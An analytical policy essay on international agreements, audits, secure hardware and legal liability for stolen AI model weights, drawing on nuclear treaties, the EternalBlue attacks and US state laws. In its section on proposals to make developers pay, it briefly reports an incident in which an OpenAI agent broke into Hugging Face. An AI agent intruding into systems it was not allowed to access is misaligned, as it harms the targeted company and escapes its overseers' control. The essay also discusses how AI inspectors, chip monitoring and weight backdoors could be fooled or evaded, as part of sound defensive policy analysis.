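In the hypothetical case where state B complains about developer L in state A, B might argue that Resolution 1540 already covers some model weights. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on a state's own control list that could help design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If A listed the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, those weights would arguably meet the definition. No court has considered this argument, and A could avoid it by leaving weights off its list.

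The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to civilian nuclear plants and to material that a state uses, stores or moves within its borders. Each party must have laws, a regulator and a protection system to prevent theft and sabotage. The convention does not cover material for military use. A similar exception in an AI agreement would leave a large gap, because an army and a company can use the same model.

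Under the convention, if someone steals nuclear material or credibly threatens to, the state concerned must as soon as possible inform other states that appear to be affected. A similar duty in an agreement on AI would be very useful to B.

The convention creates no inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear watchdog, inspects civilian nuclear sites in many countries, but mainly to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. It reviews physical security, such as guards and fences, only when a government invites an advisory team, and the findings stay confidential unless the government releases them. The United States in 2013 and China in 2017 both let such teams of foreign experts examine security at some of their nuclear sites. A state can take a dispute over the convention to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless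 the other state has opted out of the clause that allows this.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and outlines a new treaty, which would apply to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine each developer's information security, including how it protects its weights, code and training data. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military projects.

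The outline doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop, so an auditor could pass L for reaching level 3 or fail it for falling short of level 4, depending on the standard governments later wrote.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security audits, and public AI safety institutes could test the models. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, including malicious use, the host state would have to pause its development. Failing a security audit carries no separate penalty, although poorly guarded weights would be a good reason to expect malicious use. The states that join are responsible for enforcing the agreement, so A would enforce it against L.

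The proposal contains no right to coerce states that stay out. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising ways to attract members. Under one scheme they discuss, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This is close to the market ban that B could already impose alone.

A limit based on computation is an awkward way to decide whose weights need guarding. The proposals in the review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Developers also keep finding ways to train with less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes slightly more than 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years,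 well under a limit of 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the limit and add other measures. For weight security, the institutes would do better to judge a model by how much more dangerous it is than those already available for download.

### Two drafts that would ban superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November 2025 MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement with much of the same text but a larger role for the United States and China. Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, move most AI chips to monitored sites and restrict research.

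Neither draft requires a state to protect weights from theft. MIRI's document recommends better security for AI projects only in an appendix, among steps governments could take now.

The omission makes sense if the ban comes before anyone has trained a very dangerous model. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably could not yet speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is much weaker after a year in which Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability and the NSA warned of AI discoveries in codebreaking.

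A ban would also make the best existing weights more attractive to steal. A stolen model now becomes outdated quickly, but it would keep its value for years if nobody could legally train a better one.

Article IV comes closest to addressing weight security, but it also creates another place from which weights could be stolen. States must report training runs above 10²² operations and, on request, give the supervising agency checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), including the finished model. The agency must maintain "robust security practices", which neither draft defines. Most of these models would be small by today's standards, so the danger is limited unless the agency allows exceptions for larger ones.

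The drafts differ on who can see the agency's information. In the book's version, the agency doesn't share information about a declared training run unless it finds a violation. Article X of MIRI's version gives the United States and China everything the agency receives. Read literally, this could include another country's weights, although Article XIII bars states from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. A real treaty would have to settle which article prevails.

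Article V would make stolen models harder to run, though perhaps not hard enough. It would require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Two ordinary servers with eight H200s each have about the same computing speed as 16 H100s and more memory, so they would be right at the limit and stay unmonitored. They could still run the hypothetical trillion-weight model for a handful of users.

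Article VII lets the agency restrict data flow between chips and the rest of a data centre so that it can tell permitted use of a model from forbidden training. As a side effect, the restriction might slow a thief copying weights.

Both drafts require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. In the book's version, a majority of a 15-member council can order an inspection. MIRI's version requires consensus in a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. These inspections are for activities that could lead to superintelligence, so B couldn't request one merely because L guarded its weights badly.

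A state that breaks either agreement may face extra monitoring, the loss of AI hardware, sanctions or the "Protective Actions" of Article XII. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, and they may target non-parties as well as parties. They require credible evidence that the target is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. The fact that L's weights were easy to steal would not be enough for B to use the article against A.

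B might be able to use the article on Protective Actions against the thief. Both drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency in state C stole L's model and trained it further with more than 10²³ operations, the limit for modifying existing models. B could then consider Protective Actions against C. The article wouldn't apply if C only ran the stolen model to attack hospitals, without training it further.

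Only members of the agreement promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. If C had never joined, it could treat a strike as an illegal attack and retaliate.

A member can leave after a year's notice if it gives up its large chip clusters. Neither draft specifies what should happen to the departing member's model weights.

### The red line on publishing weights

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much narrower agreement that would ban publishing the weights of any AI that matches an expert virologist. They would leave protection from theft to companies and national governments, which could require break-in tests and share intelligence about attackers.

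A ban on publication is fairly easy to check, because anyone can download a published model and test it. Agreeing on which models the ban covers is harder, because a model that answers hard questions about viruses can't necessarily help an amateur make one. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests tests that would persuade policymakers either way, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

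The red line would also answer the objection that A can hardly have a duty to prevent the theft of weights that L is free to publish. If states agreed that nobody may publish certain models, they could reasonably require developers to protect those models from theft.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify inspectors, a penalty or any rule about non-parties for the red line. They look to the Biological Weapons Convention for lessons, but that convention has no inspectorate either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme after joining it.

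### The Paris Call

The most recent text is a political declaration from November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a shared responsibility for making advanced AI safe and secure. Government.nl published it under the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a diplomatic statement, which is a weaker commitment than a treaty.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to outside testing "where appropriate", ways to shut models down and shared alerts about serious incidents. Their declaration set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

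The signatories set no common limits, so B has no agreed level of security to hold L to. The promise of alerts could help B if the signatories count a theft of weights as a serious incident. Shutdown mechanisms wouldn't work on a stolen copy. The declaration doesn't give anyone a right to coerce a state that didn't sign.

| Text | Duty to protect | Who checks | Consequence of breach | Pressure on non-parties |
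|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Weapons-related materials, arguably including some weights | A committee that reads national reports | None without a new Council decision | Binds all UN members |
| Amended nuclear material convention | Civilian nuclear material and plants | Each state, with advisory teams by invitation | Possible arbitration or court case | None |
| Conditional treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues | Developers' information, at an unspecified level | Accredited private auditors | Possible pause in development | Possible trade limits |
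| Draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It | No duty to prevent theft of weights | International agency, for chips and training | Sanctions, up to Protective Actions | Protective Actions, only over superintelligence |
| MIRI's draft agreement | No duty to prevent theft of weights | International body, the United States and China | Sanctions, up to Protective Actions | Protective Actions, only over superintelligence |
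| Red line, by Hendrycks and colleagues | A ban on publishing the most dangerous weights | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Paris Call | No common level of protection | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Embarrassment | None |

### What critics of AI treaties object to

Scholefield and colleagues cite several researchers who think governments are unlikely to agree on an AI treaty soon. These researchers point to geopolitical rivalry, the different approaches of the US, China and the EU, and how long treaties take to negotiate and ratify. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards. Their objection is very strong against a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for one doesn't exist.

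It is less damaging to an agreement on weight security, because A already wants to keep L's model away from foreign spies. B would be asking for something largely in A's own interest. But promising B to guard the weights would make A answerable to a rival for its failures, and A might still refuse that.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, though those on trade or finance and those with enforcement mechanisms did better. This is a reason to put weight security into a trade agreement, under which L could sell in B as long as L kept passing an audit.

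The proposed bans could also give governments too much power. MIRI's draft gives two countries control of the council and provides for monitoring where certain researchers work. Its drafters accept that governments could abuse such measures, but think a private company with superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument depends on how close superintelligence is. An agreement limited to weight security wouldn't need the argument, because it would only have to cover people with access to the most dangerous models.

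### Why proof of security can help a thief

Suppose B promises to reopen its market once L proves that it has reached level 4. The most convincing proof would include a plan of L's network, the names of people with access to the weights and a list of flaws that L hasn't fixed. B's intelligence service would want all three. Even if B is sincere, a third country could steal B's copy of the report.

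The nuclear material convention deals with this problem by letting states withhold information that would endanger their security or the protection of the material. This keeps the secrets safe, but other governments have to take much of the material's protection on trust.

L can reveal some facts about its security at little risk. In the nineteenth century the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some of L's protections meet a similar standard, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. The rule still works if a thief has read it, though the thief shouldn't know which two people are on duty. Revealing what L's monitoring programs flag as suspicious is riskier, because a thief could then avoid that behaviour.

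A limit on how fast data can leave the building is especially suitable for checking because an inspector could measure the outgoing connection without seeing any of L's software. Someone could still carry out a disk, so L would also need to search people as they leave.

The limit works best for an unreleased model with few outside users. If 100,000 people are using a model at once and each receives 400 bytes of text a second, the data centre must send 40 megabytes a second. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would need about seven hours to copy out the hypothetical one-terabyte model.

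Other defences work only if nobody can check them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers announce they have hidden a backdoor in their weights, so that a thief would be afraid to use the weights. If the announcement were a bluff, an auditor who reported that there was no backdoor would make it useless.

### Independent auditors

A and B could ask auditors they both trust to examine L's defences in detail and report only their conclusions to B. MIRI's draft usefully requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit to approve the inspectors. A might accept the arrangement more readily as part of an airport-style exchange, in which its auditors could also examine developers in B.

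Scholefield and colleagues are comfortable with private security auditors partly because other researchers argue that these audits involve less sensitive information than tests of the models themselves. An auditor indeed doesn't need to run the model or read its weights, but a list of the ways into L's network can be as useful to a capable thief as the weights, because the thief could use it to steal them.

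An auditing firm that worked for several developers would hold several such lists and become a prime target. It could reduce the danger by working only on L's premises, leaving its notes there and sending out a short signed conclusion. But it would then have little evidence to show B if B doubted the conclusion.

If L chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them by lot from an approved list would weaken that incentive. These measures wouldn't help if A's government secretly ordered an auditing firm based in A to pass L, so the audit team should include people from countries that A can't easily pressure.

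An audit also describes L's security only at the time of the audit. If L later moves its weights to a rented data centre, the auditors' conclusions may no longer hold. The agreement would have to require L to report such changes to the auditors and let them return.

### Tests against an agreed standard

Auditors can inspect L's rules and equipment, or hire a team to try to steal a harmless file that L guards the same way as its weights. RAND's levels are useful for such a test because each specifies the attacker's staff, time and budget.

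One failed break-in is weak evidence that a developer's weights are secure. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and n teams try independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 20%, a single team would still fail four times out of five, and auditors would need to see 14 teams fail in a row before the chance of that happening fell below 5% (0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%). To rule out a p of 5% with the same confidence, they would need 59 failures.

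| RAND level | Most that one test would cost | Cost of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 million | $14 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $140 million |
| 5 | $1 billion | $14 billion |

At level 3, the full series of tests would cost less than a twentieth of the $300 million a year that better security costs L in the invented case. At level 4, the tests would be expensive, but a few developers could conceivably pay for them. A demand for level 5 is so hard to check mainly because each test would take several years, and L would have replaced the model long before the results came in.

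The calculation also makes L look more secure than the tests justify. Different teams tend to try similar attacks, so 14 failures are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be. Hired testers also can't threaten an employee's family, as a ruthless intelligence service might. The tests could give B reasonable confidence that L can stop criminals and ordinary insiders, but much less confidence that it can stop spies.

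If a team gets in, the testers should tell L, give it a fixed period to repair the flaw, test again and only then report the result to B. The period has to be short, because B remains at risk in the meantime. The airport programme normally gives governments 90 days, and a similar deadline would be a sensible starting point.

### Reports that disclose only a verdict

An inspector could tell B only whether L had passed. Nuclear negotiators have worked on this idea for decades. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could examine plutonium of a secret shape inside a closed container and show the inspector only a green or red light. Governments never put the system into regular use.

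Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would work in a similar way. An AI would examine a data centre and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model. An operator can erase the AI's memory after the visit, whereas a human inspector may pass on what they saw. The proposal is about dangerous projects, but an AI could also examine L's security records and report whether L met level 3.

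Both sides would have to trust the machine. A would worry that B had built it to smuggle out secrets, while B would worry that A had rigged it to approve everything. They could build several identical machines, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and use one of the rest. This works better for a simple radiation detector than for a large AI model, whose behaviour even its developer can't fully predict. L might also learn to write records that fooled the machine.

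Even if the inspector reports only that L has failed, every intelligence service that sees the result will know L is worth attacking now. Separate verdicts on ten controls would be worse, because a thief would learn which ones were weak.

B can get most of what it needs by checking whether L has a certificate yet. B could keep its market closed until L received one, and if new developers routinely waited months for their first certificate, not having one wouldn't prove that L was weak. Suddenly losing a certificate would reveal more, so the inspectors would need the same private repair period as the testers.

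### Hardware that holds the weights

B could rely less on people's reports if the weights stayed inside equipment designed to keep them there. The process could work like this:

1. L encrypts the weights and stores the key in a tamper-resistant device.
2. An AI chip sends the device a signed description of the software it is running.
3. The device releases the key only if the description matches software that the auditors have approved.
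4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which even L's own administrators can't read.
5. The device records each release, and the auditors check the record.

The auditors could then confirm that approved software was handling the weights, without learning much about the rest of L's network. Hendrycks and colleagues say Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features.

They are probably not secure enough yet against a state. MIRI's researchers think current chips have flaws that would let an owner get around remote monitoring. They rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop related mechanisms that could show how a chip is being used and withstand a state cheating in secret. They hope that fitting these to existing chips would take another year or two. B would also have to trust the chip's designer. Nvidia designs most AI chips, so a Chinese official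 might suspect that the American government could secretly access them.

Even with better chips, an intact seal would be weaker evidence for model weights than it is for nuclear material. The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras to watch nuclear material. An intact seal on a container of uranium is good evidence that none has been stolen, because a thief would have to remove it. Weights can be copied, so a thief could have them while the original is still in the sealed device.

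The equipment can therefore protect only weights that have never been outside it. L would have to train the model in protected hardware from the beginning and keep every checkpoint there. If L moved an existing model into the equipment, the auditors could confirm that this copy was safe, but they couldn't tell B whether someone had copied the model before the move.

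## Who is responsible when stolen weights cause harm?

The thief and anyone who uses a stolen model to hurt people bear most of the blame. The developer may also have to compensate the victims if its carelessness let an ordinary criminal take the weights, though courts have disagreed in similar cases. The host state owes compensation under international law only if it broke an obligation of its own, which is hard to show unless it ignored a specific warning. In 2017 a hacking tool stolen from the NSA, a US spy agency, helped cause billions of dollars of damage around the world, and no government appears to have asked the United States for compensation.

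### Blame, liability and state responsibility

Moral blame depends on what each party knew, intended and could have done. One party's blame doesn't reduce another's, so a developer that guarded its weights badly is just as much to blame for its carelessness, however malicious the thief was.

Civil liability concerns who must pay a victim under a country's domestic law. A court can order a company to pay even if nobody there behaved badly. A state is internationally responsible only when it breaks an international obligation, through its own officials or people acting for it. It must then make full reparation for the injury it caused.

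In the invented case, developer L in state A loses its weights and someone uses them to attack state B. The thief is to blame for the theft, and the later user for the attack. If state C ordered the theft, international law treats it as C's own act, although governments dispute whether copying weights is unlawful. L is a private company, so A isn't automatically responsible for L's carelessness. A is responsible only for its own failures, such as ignoring a warning.

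Once C has the weights, it also has to guard them. If C's agency then loses its copy to terrorists, B can make the same complaint against C that it would have made against A. C would have less of an excuse than A, since its own officials lost the weights.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The closest precedent began when the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to build a hacking tool called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained this tool and others and published them online, as Fortune (2017) reported. Nobody has publicly established who was in the group. CyberScoop reported in *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers* that it had confirmed the leaked tools belonged to the NSA.

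Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. Many organisations still had not installed the patch when WannaCry struck on 12 May. It locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The attackers demanded money to unlock the computers, but paying didn't help.

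Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Britain's health department later estimated that it cost the National Health Service alone £92 million. The damage would have been worse if a programmer hadn't found a way to switch the program off.

NotPetya followed in June and also used EternalBlue. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and that the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Bossert later confirmed to Wired that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so some of that damage would have happened without the NSA's tool.

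### Who blamed whom

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling software flaws that they couldn't keep safe. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the theft of such flaws to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He accepted that Microsoft had the "first responsibility" to address such attacks and said customers had to install updates. He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping them.

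Vladimir Putin quickly took up Smith's criticism. In the Kremlin's *TRANSCRIPT* (2017) of his remarks in Beijing on 15 May, he said Microsoft had named the American security agencies as the culprits. He described the damage to Russia as insubstantial and complained that Washington had rejected a Russian proposal for a cybersecurity agreement. He asked for high-level talks about protection against such attacks, but not for money.

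A spokesman for Germany's interior ministry responded to the criticism by saying that software companies hadn't done their homework and were blaming others for not pointing it out, according to DW's *Putin* (2017). This was a little unfair to Microsoft, which had written the faulty code but had fixed it two months before the attack.

The US government blamed the attackers. At a White House (2017) briefing in December, Bossert attributed WannaCry to North Korea and said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan joined in denouncing it. When a reporter asked how much the NSA was to blame, he answered, "No, not at all." He said the North Koreans had turned a vulnerability into a weapon and used it recklessly. Yet he also said that the government needed to protect its tools better, which is hard to reconcile with his first answer, because an agency that needs better security can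 be partly to blame for a theft.

In February 2018 Britain and then the United States attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Russia denied responsibility. If the attribution is right, Russia's military used the leaked American tool weeks after Putin complained about it.

### Why no government sent Washington a bill

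In one respect, a claim against the United States would have been easier to make than B's claim against A. The NSA is part of the American government, so its failures are the government's own, whereas B has to link A to a private company's mistakes. Even so, the injured governments directed their public accusations and sanctions at North Korea and Russia.

A claimant would have needed a rule requiring the United States to guard the tool, and evidence about a secret theft that the NSA wouldn't discuss. It would also have had to explain why it hadn't installed a free patch. Governments with hacking tools of their own had good reason not to set a precedent that a state must pay for harm done with tools stolen from it. Britain, which suffered badly, is also one of the NSA's closest partners.

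Silence for reasons like these doesn't prove that Washington owed nothing. But a government seeking compensation for stolen weights can't cite EternalBlue as a case where a state paid, or even where another state asked it to.

Private victims had little chance of successfully suing the NSA either. The American law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and in 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad. Some victims of NotPetya turned to their insurers. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that its insurers couldn't refuse to pay on the grounds that the attack was an act of war.

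Installing a single Microsoft patch was enough to protect a computer from EternalBlue, but a stolen model that can find software flaws may find new ones after its victims have fixed the old ones. A warning after a theft of weights would therefore help, but less than the NSA's warning to Microsoft did.

### When a thief uses someone else's dangerous property

Domestic courts have long dealt with keepers who lose dangerous things to thieves. In most common-law countries, a victim who sues for negligence must show that the keeper owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The keeper usually replies that the thief's crime was an intervening act that broke the legal connection between the carelessness and the harm.

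A crime doesn't always break the chain of causation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless person remains liable if the likelihood of the crime is what made the conduct careless. A bank guard who falls asleep, for example, can't excuse himself by blaming the robber. That principle helps someone suing L, because the purpose of guarding the weights is to prevent theft.

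Courts have been less willing to hold the owner of stolen property liable when the thief causes serious harm later and somewhere else. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), a thief stole dynamite from a quarry company and, more than three weeks later, used it to blow up a family's house over a hundred miles away. Indiana's Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, even if it had stored the dynamite carelessly.

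Alaska's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), after thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft. About 80,000 pounds of explosives went off and damaged buildings up to two miles away. The court held the storage company strictly liable, meaning it had to pay however careful it had been. The judges thought it wasn't so extraordinary for thieves to destroy evidence of a theft.

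L's lawyers would cite the Indiana case, because someone who steals a model will normally use it far from L's data centre. They could add that the Alaskan explosion happened where the explosives were stored, which is where the danger of keeping them is most obvious. But distance matters less for software than for dynamite, because anyone guarding a model that is good at hacking expects a thief to use it over the internet, possibly against another country.

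Strict liability is also uncertain when someone else deliberately causes the harm. English courts generally excuse the keeper of a dangerous thing if a stranger deliberately causes its escape. The *Restatement* extends strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to harm caused by other people's innocent, negligent or reckless acts, but leaves open whether it covers deliberate crimes.

### Whether L was careless, and whether it mattered

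The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. On the invented figures, better security would cost L $300 million a year and save the world $800 million, so L would be negligent without it. If a similar open-weight model appeared after six months and the danger from a theft built up slowly, as in the earlier example, the saving would fall to $50 million and L would not be negligent.

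The victim must also show that the carelessness led to the theft. Better security would have cut the chance of theft from 5% a year to 1%, so if a theft happens, there is an 80% chance that better security would have stopped it. That is enough for a court that only requires the victim to show that this was more likely than not.

But the attacker might have found another model anyway. At the rate Commey assumes, a sophisticated adversary has a 38% chance of obtaining a substitute within six months. If the attack came six months after the theft, the chance that L's carelessness made the difference would be about 50% (80% × 62%), and the case could go either way. The victim would have a much stronger case if the attacker were a small-time criminal with few alternatives.

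If thieves stole the same model from both L and a cloud company, the victim might never learn which copy the attacker used, because the files would be identical. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. A court could treat L and the cloud company the same way, provided both had been careless.

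Victims in B could sue L in B's courts, and many countries would apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. A judgment in B would be most useful if L had property or customers there. A product liability claim is less promising. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but it excuses a manufacturer who didn't put the product on the market, and that exception probably covers a thief's copy.

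### California and New York

California and New York have laws on weight security, but neither law requires a particular level of protection or gives foreign victims much help. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework. In California, the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against outsiders and insiders, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

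A Californian developer must already follow its own framework and can't make materially false statements about that framework. A company that promises to stop criminals could therefore break the law by failing to carry out its plan, while one that promised less would have less to comply with. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, as National Law Review also indicates. L saved a net $260 million a year by leaving its security as it was, so a fine of that size wouldn't change its decision.

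California's reporting rule is also narrow. Copying weights without permission is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. If a spy agency stole the weights and no one was hurt, the theft would probably not qualify, although the EU's rules would give the same company five days to report it. California's law lets officials pass reports to state bodies and the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments, so B might not be told.

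New York's law, the RAISE Act, follows California's closely. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) list security for unreleased weights among the topics a framework must cover, and the New York State Senate text has a similar definition of an incident involving weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act's main duties were therefore not yet in force in early December 2026.

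New York opened its registration portal in November. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers must register by the start of January and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial regulator, which has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks for almost a decade, will write detailed rules and enforce the law. Its rules could be more specific about weights.

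A proposed successor, described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would go further and add independent audits by state-licensed auditors. These audits could at least test whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois has also passed a law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Congress could still replace these state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have suspended state rules on AI development. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), and all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards.

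### Proposals to make developers pay

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI. He was responding to an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it. He says developers cannot eliminate all of the danger to digital infrastructure, whatever precautions they take.

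His argument fits theft fairly well, since Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers. Under strict liability, victims also would not have to prove what went wrong inside a secretive company. But theft is a deliberate crime, and courts would still have to decide whether strict liability makes a developer responsible for harm that follows from someone else's crime.

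Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some American senators for legislation that would make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses them. Such a law would have to specify whether it covers misuse by someone who stole the model, because a developer has far less control over a thief than over a customer.

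Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical of lawsuits as a way to govern AI during its rapid development. He proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies. A developer that met their standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. A thief isn't a customer, so the proposal as he describes it wouldn't protect L from lawsuits after a theft. Legislators could extend the protection to cover theft by a superpower if an independent body had certified that L could stop criminals and insiders.

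Critics of liability also point out that if a developer had to pay for harm from stolen weights but not from published ones, it could avoid liability by publishing them. The threat of lawsuits might also discourage a company from admitting a theft, just when a prompt warning would do the most good.

The biggest problem is that L can't pay for a catastrophe. Better security would cut the yearly chance of the hypothetical $200 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points (4% × 10%). If L had to pay for all the damage, better security would save it an average of $800 million a year, well above the $300 million cost. But if L is worth only $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, and the saving falls to $200 million. Liability alone would make the security worthwhile only if L had at least $75 billion to lose.

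The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts could get around this by imposing extra damages in smaller cases, where the developer can still pay, to reflect the much greater disaster it risked. If a stolen model caused a $10 million power cut and could easily have caused a pandemic, L would also pay for some of the pandemic risk. That could work as an incentive, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

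### How nuclear law deals with theft

Countries with nuclear power plants faced a similar problem with stolen fuel and adopted a much clearer rule. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault. The conventions direct nearly all claims to the operator, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier or a guard was to blame.

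The conventions explicitly keep the operator liable if stolen nuclear material later causes a nuclear incident. The original Vienna text lets victims sue for damage from stolen material up to 20 years after the theft. The operator is excused if war or civil war caused the incident, but not if ordinary crime did. It can try to recover what it pays from anyone who deliberately caused the damage. A convention on oil pollution, by contrast, excuses a ship's owner if a third party intentionally caused all the harm.

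In exchange, the operator's liability is usually limited. It must carry insurance or other financial security, and the host state must cover any shortfall up to the limit. The latest version of the Paris Convention requires a limit of at least €700 million.

Under a convention like this for AI, victims could sue L without proving carelessness or answering the argument about the thief's intervening crime, and an insurer would be there to pay. Insurers might also refuse to cover a developer that couldn't show reasonable security.

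It would do less to prevent theft. With a limit of $700 million, better security would reduce L's expected payments by only $2.8 million a year. Nuclear safety depends mainly on licences and inspections, and an AI convention would need similar measures.

Stolen uranium is also easier to trace than stolen weights. Investigators can often connect nuclear material with its source, but victims of an AI-enabled attack may not know which model the attacker used, let alone whose copy it was. The two countries with most of the leading developers are also largely outside this system. China has joined neither convention, and the United States has joined only a related agreement on supplementary compensation.

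### The 2006 principles on allocating loss

The International Law Commission adopted a more general scheme in 2006 for dangerous but lawful activities. Under its principles, a state should make sure that people abroad who are harmed by such an activity on its territory get prompt and adequate compensation, even if the state itself did nothing wrong. It should make operators liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance. If that does not cover the compensation, the state should make sure that more money is available. Foreign victims should be able to use the same courts as local ones.

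This is close to what B's citizens need, because it covers cases where weights are stolen but A hasn't breached an obligation. However, the principles aren't a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, so A can ignore them without breaking the law. They also share the 2001 articles' focus on physical consequences, which fits model weights badly.

Their definition of an operator as the person "in command or control of the activity" when the incident occurs creates another problem. If the incident is an attack on a hospital, the operator is the attacker, who is unlikely to have insurance. B would have to argue that the theft was the incident, since L still controlled the weights at that moment. The nuclear conventions avoid this argument by dealing with theft directly.

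### Three thefts compared

The three variants below all end with an attack on hospitals and companies in B that costs $10 billion.

| Party | Criminals rob L | B's agents rob L and lose the model | A ignores B's warning, and criminals rob L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief and user | Mainly to blame | The user is mainly to blame | Mainly to blame |
| L | May be liable if it couldn't stop ordinary criminals | Probably not liable if the spies were too capable to stop | Liability depends partly on what A told it |
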